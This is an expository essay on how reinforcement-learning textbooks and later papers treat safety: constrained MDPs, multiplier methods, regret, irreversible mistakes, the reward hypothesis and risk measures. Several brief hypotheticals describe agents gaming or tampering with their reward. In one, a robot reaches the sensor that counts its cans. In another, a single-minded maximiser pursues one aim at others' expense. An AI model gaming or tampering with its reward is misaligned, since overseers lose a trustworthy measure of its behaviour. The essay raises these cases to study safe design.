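Sutton and Barto begin with simulators, where an agent can make mistakes without doing real damage and can gather data quickly and cheaply. But they think agents will need to learn in the real world to reach their full potential, partly because simulations are often not accurate enough, especially in education, healthcare and other areas where the results depend on how people behave.

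One danger of learning in the real world is a badly chosen reward. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. They also cite a 1964 book by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, which uses the story of a magic monkey's paw that grants wishes too literally. They refer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book for a modern discussion. They conclude that careful reward design is essential when people can't check an agent's actions beforehand or easily interrupt it. That conclusion suggests two safeguards, human approval and a way to stop the agent, but they don't explain how to build either.

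Sutton and Barto's problem setup raises a related difficulty. In Chapter 3 they treat the reward calculation as part of the environment, because it defines the agent's task and so the agent must be unable to change it arbitrarily. This is true by definition in a textbook problem, but in a real building the can-collecting robot might be able to reach the sensor that counts the cans. The designer then has to protect the sensor, since drawing the boundary elsewhere in the model would not stop the robot.

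The other danger is harm during learning. Sutton and Barto ask how an agent can get enough experience to learn a good policy without harming its environment, other agents or itself. They add that a more realistic aim is "keeping the probability of harm acceptably low". Researchers now study this requirement, a chance constraint that applies during learning, as safe exploration. The book gives no formula or algorithm for it.

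Sutton and Barto list hard and soft constraints, robust and risk-sensitive policies, and multiple objectives as ways to reduce the risks of optimisation. The list takes up one sentence and has no citations, despite decades of earlier work on constraints and exponential utility. Most chapters end with notes that guide readers to the literature, but the notes to Chapter 17 stop at Section 17.5, so a student who wants to add a constraint to an agent will find no references for the list there either.

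Sutton and Barto look mainly to control engineering for ways to make reinforcement learning safe. Engineers who automate aircraft and chemical plants have always had to deal with controllers that could cause disasters. They build careful models, check them, test extensively, and use theory to show that adaptive controllers will remain stable. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that such guarantees depend on assumptions that may be wrong, but they still consider it urgent to adapt these methods to reinforcement learning.

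The comparison is reasonable, but it is harder to act on than Sutton and Barto suggest. They write in their preface that their choice of topics reflects a long-standing interest in model-free methods that need little computation. A reader who has mastered these methods would have to learn a good deal of modelling before using what control engineers know. The memory controller is the book's best example of combining reinforcement learning with engineering knowledge, because the engineers supplied the rules for safe operation and the agent learned everything else.

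Sutton and Barto end the section fairly optimistically. They expect that the benefits of AI can outweigh the disruption, and they think the hazards of reinforcement learning are not completely different from those that engineers already manage. They also write that developers have an obligation to follow and extend the best practices of similar technologies.

### The first edition and later statements

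The 1998 edition was about half as long as the 2018 edition. The preface to the second edition says that the final chapter now includes a discussion of reinforcement learning's effects on society. Watson's victory, the memory controller and Sutton's note on the reward hypothesis all came after 1998. The first edition already had the cliff example, with the same comparison between Sarsa and Q-learning, but included Expected Sarsa only as an exercise. For twenty years, then, the cliff example was the closest thing to a lesson on safety that most of the book's readers would have met. Sutton and Barto recall that AI was still mostly a promise when they wrote the first edition in the mid-1990s, which may explain why they said so little about its dangers.

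Sutton and Barto spoke about safety again in March 2025, when they won the Turing Award. Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* cites a *Financial Times* interview in which Barto said that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards "is not good engineering practice". He compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. heise's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* reports that he also said engineers should try to limit the harmful effects of technology and that he did not see AI companies doing so. Both men criticised the pace of AI development and the race between companies.

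Barto's criticism is consistent with the book's final section, where he and Sutton asked developers to learn from established engineering. His tone was sharper in 2025 because companies were by then releasing products to the public on a large scale. The bridge comparison is about testing before release, so it is closer to the Adobe case than to cliff walking. Neither report mentions constraints, risk measures or any other technical method. The 2018 edition is still the latest, so students who want such methods from Sutton and Barto have to find them in Chapters 16 and 17.

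## Szepesvári's 2010 book and his 2020 case for simple problems first

Csaba Szepesvári, a colleague of Sutton's at the University of Alberta, published one of the shortest textbooks on reinforcement learning in 2010. He also wrote one of the clearest accounts of why constraints need different mathematics, but it appeared ten years later, in a March 2020 blog post. The post ended by advising researchers to study simpler problems first.

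### The 2010 book

In the preface to *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Szepesvári says that he treats only expected discounted reward because it is widely used and is the easiest criterion to handle mathematically. He kept the text and appendix to 72 pages so that newcomers could get an overview quickly. No heading in the book contains the word "constraint", "risk" or "safety", and the bibliography of 207 works leaves out Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs.

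Szepesvári's book covers risk in part of one sentence. The last chapter lists topics he had no room for, including learning "under some other optimization criteria". The works he cites there include a 1994 paper by Matthias Heger on risk in reinforcement learning and a 2002 paper by Vivek Borkar and Sean Meyn on risk-sensitive control. He also cites his own work with Michael Littman, so he knew this literature. A reader who doesn't look up the citations can't tell that the phrase refers to risk.

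In some examples in an online draft of the book, Szepesvári (2009) handles forbidden actions by replacing them with allowed ones. If a warehouse manager orders more than the warehouse can hold, for instance, the model reduces the order to the amount that fills it. Where such replacements would make the model unnatural, he suggests listing the admissible actions for each state, as in Bertsekas's basic problem.

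Another example is a gambler who wants to reach a target fortune and gets a reward of 1 on reaching it and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total reward is the probability of success. Geibel and Wysotzki measured the probability of an error in the same way. The draft also mentions estimating the probability that a large power grid will fail, as an application of the algorithms that predict values. A student can therefore learn from Szepesvári how to estimate a given policy's probability of failure, but not how to find the best policy that keeps this probability below a limit.

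Szepesvári does use the word "dangerous" in the book, to warn about algorithms that switch abruptly to a new policy. If the value estimates behind the switch are wrong, the algorithm may struggle to recover, so he suggests that smaller changes might work better. His concern is whether the algorithm will keep learning, but this is good advice for a physical robot too.

### Regret

Szepesvári gives exploration ten pages, a large share of such a short book, and his main concern is speed. He describes a chain of n states in which one action moves the agent forward and two move it back. An agent that starts at one end and chooses actions at random needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to reach the other end, which is more than three million steps when there are 20 states. An agent that explores systematically needs a number of steps roughly proportional to n.

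The usual measure of how well an agent explores is its regret, the reward it loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. If ρ is the best possible long-run average reward per step, the regret after T steps is

Tρ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

A good algorithm makes the regret grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step goes to zero.

Regret includes harm only if the reward does. For the delivery robot, ρ is 10, the average pay on the short route. A robot that always takes the short route has an average regret of 0 over a hundred trips, although it breaks about ten things. The fair-coin robot, which is the best under the owner's limit, has an average regret of 200, so regret ranks it below the robot that breaks the limit.

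Most of the algorithms that Szepesvári presents for keeping regret low follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. UCB1, the simplest, is for problems with a single state. It gives each action a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus:

average reward + R√(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of steps so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and rewards lie between −R and R. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The bonus is large for actions it has rarely tried.

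Suppose the delivery robot has a third route. Its rewards range from 1 to 11, so subtracting 6 from every reward gives an R of 5. After 100 trips, the robot has taken the short route 90 times with an average of 10, the long route 8 times with an average of 6, and the third route twice, breaking something and earning 1 each time. On the original scale, the scores are 11.6, 11.4 and 11.7, so UCB1 picks the third route again. This is sensible if a breakage reduces pay by only 10, because two trips are weak evidence. But if the third route goes through a nursery, two breakages are enough reason to stop using it.

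UCRL2 applies the same principle to MDPs with several states. It finds the models of the environment that are consistent with the data so far, picks the one that allows the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for that model. Vignola and colleagues also keep a set of plausible models, but they require a policy to be safe in all of them.

### Mistakes that the agent can undo

The expected regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most proportional to

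D|S| √(|A| T ln T)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. D is the diameter of the MDP, the average number of steps that the agent needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. The diameter limits how much a mistake can cost, because from any bad state the agent can get back to a good one in about D steps. If some state has no way back, D is infinite and the bound is empty, as Szepesvári points out.

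The assumption holds for a robot that spends one step in a workshop after each breakage, but not for one that can fall down a lift shaft.

No algorithm can avoid the assumption altogether. Suppose an agent faces two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, the other to a room that gives no reward, and neither room has an exit. If the agent doesn't know which door is which, then in at least one of the two arrangements it chooses the wrong door with probability at least one half. Its expected regret over T steps in that arrangement is at least T/2. More experience doesn't help, because the agent learns which room it chose only after it can no longer leave.

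In 2010 Szepesvári knew of only one algorithm, by Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari, with a regret bound for MDPs that contain states the agent may be unable to revisit. The algorithm needs some advance knowledge about the MDP. He explains that an agent would lose a lot of reward in telling such states apart from states that are merely hard to reach.

The book also covers another measure, which counts the steps on which the agent's expected future return falls short of the best possible by more than a set margin. This measure penalizes irreversible mistakes even less. The best possible return from inside the worthless room is 0, and the agent achieves it on every step, so choosing the wrong door counts as one mistake however long the agent stays in the room.

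### The lecture notes and *Bandit Algorithms*

Szepesvári later taught a graduate course on the theory of reinforcement learning. The University of Alberta's *CMPUT 653* page lists three core problems: planning with a known model or simulator, learning from a fixed batch of data, and learning online. The lecture titles from 2021 to 2023, listed in the menu of RL Theory's *Online RL*, don't mention constraints, risk or safety. The successor course covered only planning and online learning, according to RL Theory's *CMPUT 605* (2023). The second lecture uses occupancy measures, but to prove a basic theorem about ordinary MDPs.

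*Bandit Algorithms*, which Szepesvári published with Tor Lattimore in 2020, has more than 500 pages on exploration in one-state and related problems. On a 2025 course page, *cmput 365 w25*, he describes it as having "everything and more than what you wanted to know" about the subject, and the 2010 book as "Almost good still". None of the 38 chapter titles in *Bandit Algorithms* mentions constraints, risk or safety. An early chapter explains that judging by expected reward is risk-neutral and that a cautious person might choose differently, but the book measures most algorithms by regret. The last chapter extends regret to MDPs, again assuming a finite diameter.

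Szepesvári and his group had studied a form of safe exploration called "conservative bandits", in which a learner may experiment only while its total reward stays close to what a known default action would have earned.

### Two states and two rewards

Szepesvári wrote the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, after Eugene Feinberg, a pioneer of constrained MDPs, visited his department. His opening example is a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. He thinks most real problems are easiest to state with several objectives, and he asks whether one reward could replace them.

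His first example has two states, left and right, and two reward functions. In the right state, the agent can only stay, which earns 1 under both functions. In the left state, it can stay, which earns 0 under both, or move right, which earns 1 under the main function and −1 under the second. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the first step counts, and the expected reward under the second function must be at least 0.

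Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability that the agent stays there. The two expected rewards are

main reward: β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

second reward: −β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

The limit requires β(1 − p) ≤ 1 − β. If β is above one half, the best choice is the smallest p that meets the limit, p = (2β − 1)/β, which gives a main reward of 2(1 − β).

| Chance of starting left | Best chance of staying | Main reward | Best deterministic policy |
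|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 3/4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The state, the actions and the limit are the same in every row, but the right behaviour in the left state depends on how often runs start there. This can't happen in an ordinary MDP. The 2009 draft of the book defines an optimal agent as one that maximises expected return "irrespectively of how the process is started", but no such agent exists in this example.

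The limit holds only on average over all starts. Runs that begin on the right collect more of the second reward than the limit requires, which lets runs that begin on the left fall short. With β = 0.6, the runs that begin on the left average −2/3, well below the limit. If the second reward measured patients' safety, the policy would protect the average patient by exposing one group to more harm. A designer who objects can impose the limit separately for each starting state. The agent would then have to stay on the left every time. Szepesvári mentions a paper in which Steven Bohez and colleagues at DeepMind suggest imposing limits for many starting states at once.

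### Why memory doesn't help

Szepesvári next shows that stationary policies are enough if they may randomise. He uses the occupancy-measure argument behind the linear programme.

For example, the delivery robot could alternate between routes, starting with the long one. With γ = 0.9, it makes about 5.26 discounted long trips and 4.74 short ones. A robot that takes the short route with probability 0.474 on every trip has the same discounted totals. Both earn about 78.9 and stay within the limit of 0.5 discounted breakages.

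The two robots are equivalent only in their expected totals. In ten trips, the alternating robot takes the short route exactly five times, while the other might take it twice or eight times. An owner who cares about the spread of outcomes, or who wants a limit to hold on every run, may still prefer a policy with memory.

### Deterministic policies and Hamiltonian cycles

Randomised policies can be hard to defend. Szepesvári writes that if chance decides what each customer sees on a website, people will ask who is accountable for the result and how to explain or reproduce it. The same goes for self-driving cars. Recording the random numbers would make the behaviour reproducible but would not justify it.

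A designer might therefore want the best deterministic policy, but even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a proof based on a result by Feinberg. The proof uses a standard hard problem, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a traveller in a network of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once and return to the start.

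The proof turns the road network into an MDP. Each town is a state, each road out of it is an action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the home town. A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a given town, so the agent either returns home at regular intervals or never returns. If it returns every m steps, its discounted return is

1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ)

In an example with four towns and γ = 1/2, returning home every two steps gives a value of 4/3, every three steps 8/7, every four steps 16/15, and never returning gives 1. Two limits, one for "at least" and one for "at most", fix the value at exactly 16/15. A deterministic policy can meet both only by returning home every four steps. It can't visit any other town twice on the way, because it would then repeat the same loop forever and never reach home, so it must visit each of the four towns once. Any method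 that could tell whether such a policy exists would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

Allowing randomised policies makes the problem easy. If one policy comes home every two steps and another never comes home, choosing the first with probability 0.2 and the second otherwise gives an expected return of 0.2 × 4/3 + 0.8 × 1 = 16/15. Some stationary randomised policy has the same expected return, and linear programming can find it even if the network has no Hamiltonian cycle.

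The hard cases require great precision. With 20 towns, a full tour gives a return of about 1.00000095 and an agent that never comes home gets 1, so both would pass if the designer accepted an error of 0.00001. The proof therefore doesn't rule out fast methods that meet the limits approximately, and Jeremy McMahan has since found some. In 2024 he gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds nearly optimal deterministic policies for runs of fixed length. A 2025 paper extended the approach to many more kinds of constraint, including chance constraints, for designers who can tolerate a small violation.

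### The right multiplier and the wrong policy

Many researchers believed that a suitable reward could replace a constraint. The published meta-review of *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) recommends accepting the paper, but says that constraints can typically be made part of the reward and that stating them directly is often just easier. Szepesvári calls this kind of reasoning the scalarisation fallacy. He accepts that a correct multiplier exists but argues that knowing it isn't enough.

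His explanation treats the problem as a game between the policy and the multiplier. For the delivery robot, the policy chooses q, the probability of the short route, to maximise

6 + 4q − λ(0.1q − 0.05)

and an opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 to minimise it. At λ = 40, all policies tie at 8.

They differ once the opponent changes λ. If the robot always takes the short route, the expression is 10 − 0.05λ, and the opponent can make it as low as it likes by raising λ. If the robot always takes the long route, the expression is 6 + 0.05λ, which the opponent can lower to 6 by setting λ to 0. The expression stays at 8 for every λ only when q = 0.5.

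Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move at random with equal probability, she breaks even on average with any strategy, including always playing rock. But once Bob notices that she always plays rock, he'll switch to paper. Her only safe strategy is to do the same as Bob and pick each move at random with equal probability. A designer who fixes a penalty and then solves an ordinary MDP is like Alice assuming that Bob will never react.

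### Which should change faster, the policy or the multiplier?

If the multiplier has to react, an algorithm can adjust it and the policy together. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proposes small steps in the direction that improves each one. For the robot, these are

q ← q + a(4 − 0.1λ)

λ ← λ + b(0.1q − 0.05)

with q kept between 0 and 1 and λ at 0 or above. The step sizes a and b both shrink over time, but a shrinks faster, so the multiplier soon changes much more quickly than the policy. Mathematicians call this a two-timescale method.

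Whether the policy settles depends on which updates faster, the multiplier or the policy. If the multiplier is faster, then whenever q is above 0.5, λ rises past 40 before q has moved far, and pushes q back down. Whenever q is below 0.5, λ falls below 40 and q rises again, so the policy settles at 0.5. If the policy is faster, it has time to switch completely to whichever route is better at the current multiplier. The multiplier then settles at 40 while the policy keeps jumping between the two routes, as it does under the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues.

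Szepesvári simulated both a slow policy and a slow multiplier on a problem with one state and two actions, where the right probability of the first action is one half. Each time, only the variable with the smaller steps converged. Yet he found that nearly all published two-timescale algorithms for constrained MDPs make the multiplier the slow variable, beginning with a 2005 paper by Borkar. He suggests this is because a fast policy lets researchers reuse any existing MDP algorithm and makes the analysis simpler.

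His objection applies more to the last policy that such an algorithm produces than to the whole sequence. A robot that keeps switching routes still meets its limit in the long run. But if an engineer stops the training and installs the current policy, the robot may always take the short route and break twice as much as the limit allows.

Szepesvári acknowledges that the proposed remedy has weaknesses too. John Danskin's theorem, which motivates it, assumes conditions that this problem doesn't meet, and Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the method works. He also found the slow convergence in his simulation worrying. By a rough calculation for his example, the probability still swings about 0.1 above and below one half after 10,000 updates, and halving the swings takes sixteen times as many updates.

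Szepesvári already uses two-timescale methods in the 2010 book for actor-critic algorithms, which estimate the value of the current policy quickly and improve the policy slowly. To turn such an algorithm into his 2020 proposal, a student would have to add a second reward, a value estimate for it and one line that updates the multiplier.

### His open questions since 2020

Szepesvári ended the post with a list of open questions, and researchers have since answered several of them, at least in part.

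Szepesvári asked for a strongly polynomial algorithm for finite constrained MDPs with a fixed discount factor. A linear programming algorithm is weakly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps grows moderately with the size of the problem and the number of digits in the data. It is strongly polynomial if that growth doesn't depend on the digits. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that linear programming has had weakly polynomial algorithms since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that two standard methods are strongly polynomial for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor, but his result doesn't cover constrained MDPs.

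In November 2026 OpenAI resolved the question for all linear programmes with a strongly polynomial algorithm. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) dates its release to 24 November. Discounted constrained MDPs are linear programmes, so this also resolves Szepesvári's question. The discount factor γ doesn't need to be fixed, because it is one of the numbers in the data.

The practical effect on safety is likely to be small. Engineers could already solve these programmes, and the algorithm still needs a known model. It also finds randomised policies, so finding a feasible deterministic one remains NP-hard.

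Progress on multiplier methods matters more for learning agents. In 2023 Dongsheng Ding, Chen-Yu Wei, Kaiqing Zhang and Alejandro Ribeiro proved that the policy itself, not just an average over time, can converge to the best constrained policy. Their two methods update the policy and the multiplier at the same speed, instead of using Szepesvári's two speeds. To damp the oscillation, one method adds a small bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a small penalty on large multipliers. The other corrects each step using the change in direction since the previous step.

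Szepesvári also asked how much data a learner needs if it has a simulator. He helped to answer this himself for finite problems, in a 2022 paper with Sharan Vaswani and Lin Yang. If the learner may exceed the limit slightly, it needs about as much data as it would without a constraint. If the final policy must meet the limit exactly, the requirement grows by a factor of about

1/((1 − γ)²ζ²)

where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the limit. Halving the margin quadruples the data. The learner needs the extra data because it has to aim for a stricter limit to allow for its own errors, and a small margin leaves little room for this.

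For exploration without a simulator, the post already listed several new papers. Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta proved that both the regret and the total violation of the constraints grow roughly as √T. The average violation goes to zero, but the total can keep growing, and much of the harm may come early. Liyuan Zheng and Lillian Ratliff proved a stronger guarantee, that with high probability every policy the learner uses meets the constraints, but they assumed that the learner knows the transition probabilities and starts with a safe policy.

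### Should simpler problems come first?

Szepesvári concludes in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that constrained MDPs are genuinely different from ordinary ones, so the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" unless the problem has no such constraints. He also concludes that researchers should give priority to understanding simpler problems thoroughly before they work on more complex ones, because gradient methods developed for a single reward also work with constraints once an algorithm keeps adjusting the multiplier. He adds that this advice needs moderation and should not keep anyone from hard problems altogether.

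The two conclusions are compatible, and the 2021 paper *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* supports both for a larger class of problems that includes constrained MDPs. It shows that no fixed reward can express the goals of these problems, then solves the problems as a game in which one player keeps changing the reward and the other learns a policy for it. The policy player can be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

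Safety filters, which Szepesvári discusses in his notes, also support his case. A filter sits between the agent and the environment and changes any unsafe action before it takes effect. The agent can treat the filter as part of the environment and maximise a single reward, as the memory controller in Sutton and Barto's book does. All the work on safety then goes into the filter. The linear programming result fits his advice too, because an algorithm for a more basic problem settled a question about constrained MDPs.

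But the argument from gradient methods does not cover much of the field. Only three of the 34 entries in the 2010 book's list of algorithms are policy-gradient methods. Algorithms such as Q-learning choose the action with the highest value, so apart from ties and exploration they produce deterministic policies, and a changing multiplier makes them jump from one policy to another. Ten years spent perfecting Q-learning for a single reward would not have solved this problem.

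Starting with simple problems works best when the simple problem is part of the harder one, as maximising a single reward is for multiplier methods and safety filters. It works less well when the simplification removes the difficulty itself. Theorists who assume a finite diameter can prove strong results about exploration, which help a robot that loses a step in the workshop after each breakage. Those results give no guarantee for the robot near the lift shaft, however efficient the algorithms become. That robot needs some knowledge of the danger before it starts to learn, and a theory of how to use such knowledge has to include irreversible mistakes from the beginning.

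## Why a single expected reward stayed at the centre of teaching, 2004 to 2026

The textbook authors all knew some of the work on constraints and risk, yet they built their teaching around one expected reward. Three of their reasons are on record. Sutton wrote down the reward hypothesis in 2004, and if it is true, a course needs only one reward. Szepesvári wrote in 2010 that expected discounted reward is the easiest criterion to handle mathematically. Puterman and Chan observed that most of the literature is risk-neutral. The authors may also have thought that penalties were good enough in games and simulators, where failure does no harm, and that constraints and risk belonged to other disciplines. These last two explanations are inferences that none of the authors states.

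### Is one reward enough?

Sutton has defended the hypothesis firmly. According to an AI Alignment Forum post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who work on learning with several rewards at once, he told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". *Reward is Enough*, which he wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in 2021, went further and argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence as a whole. In one example, an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help or build a company.

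Silver and his co-authors accepted that designers often have several aims. In passages quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a response to their paper, they wrote that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and risk-averse utilities, and that solving the general problem also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is itself a special case of the general problem, which allows any number of rewards. They also compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues one harmless-sounding aim at the expense of everything else.

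The best support for the hypothesis is a theorem. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between them. They prove that a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can express this ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
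2. Transitivity: the preferences never go round in a circle.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when the designer mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step in front of two histories changes the difference in value between them only by a discount factor.

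When all five hold, the value of a history is r + γ × (value of the rest), where r and γ may both depend on the first step. This is the recursion behind the Bellman equation. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had proved related results a year earlier in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). They also point out that if the goal is only to follow a particular deterministic policy, a designer can always write a reward for it by giving +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other.

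A limit on average cost violates the third condition. Bowling and colleagues show this with an example of four possible histories. The delivery robot is another example, because its owner wants the highest pay with an average of at most 0.05 breakages per trip.

| Option | Average pay | Breakages per trip | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 8 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Short route | 10 | 0.1 | No |
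| Half fair coin, half long route | 7 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Half short route, half long route | 8 | 0.05 | Yes |

The owner prefers the fair coin to the short route. The preference reverses when each is mixed equally with the long route, because the mixture with the short route is now within the limit and has a higher expected reward.

Continuity fails too. The owner prefers the fair coin to the long route and the long route to the short route, so continuity requires some mixture of the fair coin and the short route to be exactly as good as the long route. No such mixture exists. Adding even a small share of short trips to the fair coin takes the robot over the limit, which makes the mixture worse than the long route, and adding none leaves the fair coin, which is better than the long route.

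A regulator who caps the breakage rate of a whole fleet has good reason to treat a risky trip differently when other robots are making harmless ones, because the harmless trips lower the rate. So for safety limits, a defender of the hypothesis can't convincingly call the owner irrational just because the first four conditions are the standard axioms of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s.

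Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), prove more specific results about three kinds of task. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right one best, which is more than Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's simple reward provides. Learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, they argue, so the order of the others matters too.

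For tasks with several objectives, Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can rank policies correctly only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. Rankings that impose a limit on one objective almost never meet this condition. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route with probability q. The owner prefers higher values of q up to 0.5, but ranks any policy with q above 0.5 below every policy that respects the limit. Under any single reward, the robot's expected return is linear in q, so it cannot rise until q reaches 0.5 and then fall.

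Their result on risk concerns utility functions of the total return, such as its logarithm or exponential. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no ordinary reward has a total that equals such a function of the original return for every conceivable history. A designer may be able to write a reward that works in a particular environment, but this takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and the same reward may produce different behaviour in another.

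The third kind of task concerns what the agent could do, rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known building, a designer can penalise every state from which the agent cannot return. But no single reward expresses the instruction in every building. This matters for the robot near the lift shaft, because its designer wants it to avoid irreversible mistakes in unmapped places.

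Part of the hypothesis still holds if the reward may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four conditions are then enough, and many risk-averse goals meet those four. A limit on expected cost does not, so even a history-dependent reward can't express it. Such rewards are also hard to learn from. Vamplew and colleagues consider a task where one objective has to reach a threshold by the end of a run. The designer can't tell whether the agent has succeeded until the run is over, so the agent gets no reward before then.

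The strongest reply to these results is to give up a fixed reward but keep the ordinary algorithms. In *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Tom Zahavy, Satinder Singh and two DeepMind colleagues consider goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure. Suppose a patrol robot should divide its time equally between two floors. A designer can measure its failure by x² + y², where x and y are the shares of time it spends on each floor. This is lowest when both are one half. As with the delivery robot's penalties, no fixed reward makes this split the only best policy.

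After each round, a second algorithm sets the rewards for the two floors to −2x and −2y, where x and y are the average shares so far, so the less-visited floor has the higher reward. The robot solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with these rewards and goes to that floor. It soon visits both floors equally often, and after K rounds the score of its average shares is within 1/(2K²) of the best possible. In general, the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√K. The same method handles limits on expected cost, with the second algorithm adjusting the multiplier.

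This is a good argument for teaching ordinary reinforcement learning first, because a student can reuse all of it. It is a weaker argument for stopping there, since the student also needs the second algorithm, which Szepesvári's 2010 book and Sutton and Barto's 2018 edition leave out. The method, like those Szepesvári criticised, guarantees a good average but not a good final policy. It also doesn't help with most measures of risk, because an occupancy measure doesn't record how much the total return varies from run to run.

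### The mathematics of risk

Szepesvári's reason, that expected reward is easiest to handle, is well supported for risk. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-step example. The agent first either stops with no reward or takes a gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it gambles, it then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the agent's score is the mean of its total reward minus three times the variance.

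| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward at the second step. The Bellman recursion can't find this plan because it works backwards and fixes one choice for the second step before the first reward is known. The agent is in the same state whether the first reward was 0 or 1, so a policy that depends only on the state can't treat the two cases differently.

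The plan is also strange because an agent that wins 1 in the first step has to turn down another 1 in the second. If it reconsidered at that point, it would take the reward, since a certain 1 is better than a certain 0. A criterion is time-consistent if an agent that follows it never has a reason to abandon its own plan partway through. Variance is not time-consistent, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that someone who has been lucky early may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance small.

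Finding the best plan can also take an impractical amount of computing. To show this, Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn a number puzzle into an MDP. With probability one half, the run ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through a series of states, and in each one it must add that state's number to its total or subtract it. The variance is zero only if this total also comes to 0, so to achieve zero variance the agent has to split the numbers into two groups with the same sum. It can do this with 3, 5 and 8, but not with 3, 5 and 9. The problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that is always fast for long lists of large numbers.

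Finding the lowest variance for a given mean is easier when rewards are small whole numbers. If every reward is a whole number between −10 and 10 and a run has 100 steps, the total can take only 2,001 different values. A computer can then include the running total in the state and solve the problem by linear programming. But if the policy may use only the original state and the time, the problem is hard even with small numbers. Progress since then has been slow. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the problem as lacking an efficient approach before proposing an algorithm for it.

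Limits on probability are also hard to handle by working backwards. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming* (2008), describe an agent that passes through one of two middle states and must have at least a 50% chance of a positive return overall. The best policy, with an expected return of 1.32, gives a 60% chance of a positive return from one middle state and only 47.5% from the other. Working backwards can't find this policy, because the right choice in each middle state depends on how likely the agent is to reach the other.

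Defourny and colleagues suggest requiring a 50% chance in each state separately, which makes the problem solvable step by step. The expected return falls only slightly, to 1.29. If the policy has to be deterministic, it falls more, from 1.12 to 0.92. They also question the original limit, asking why an agent that knows it is in one state should care how likely it was to be in the other. The regulator with a fleet has reason to care because some of the other robots are in that other state.

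Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that in undiscounted problems of fixed length, dynamic programming can optimise only expected return and exponential utility exactly. This remains true in distributional reinforcement learning, where the algorithm tracks the whole distribution of returns instead of just the mean. Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one, and a recursion can compute the variance of a fixed policy's return exactly and its CVaR approximately.

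Researchers have tried several ways to make CVaR fit, including nested CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step. If the delivery robot makes two short trips, its nested CVaR for the worst 10% of cases is 1 + 1 = 2, the total if it breaks something on both trips. The ordinary CVaR of the total is only 1.1, because the robot breaks something on both trips in just one run in a hundred. Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the nested version an inaccurate approximation that is difficult to interpret.

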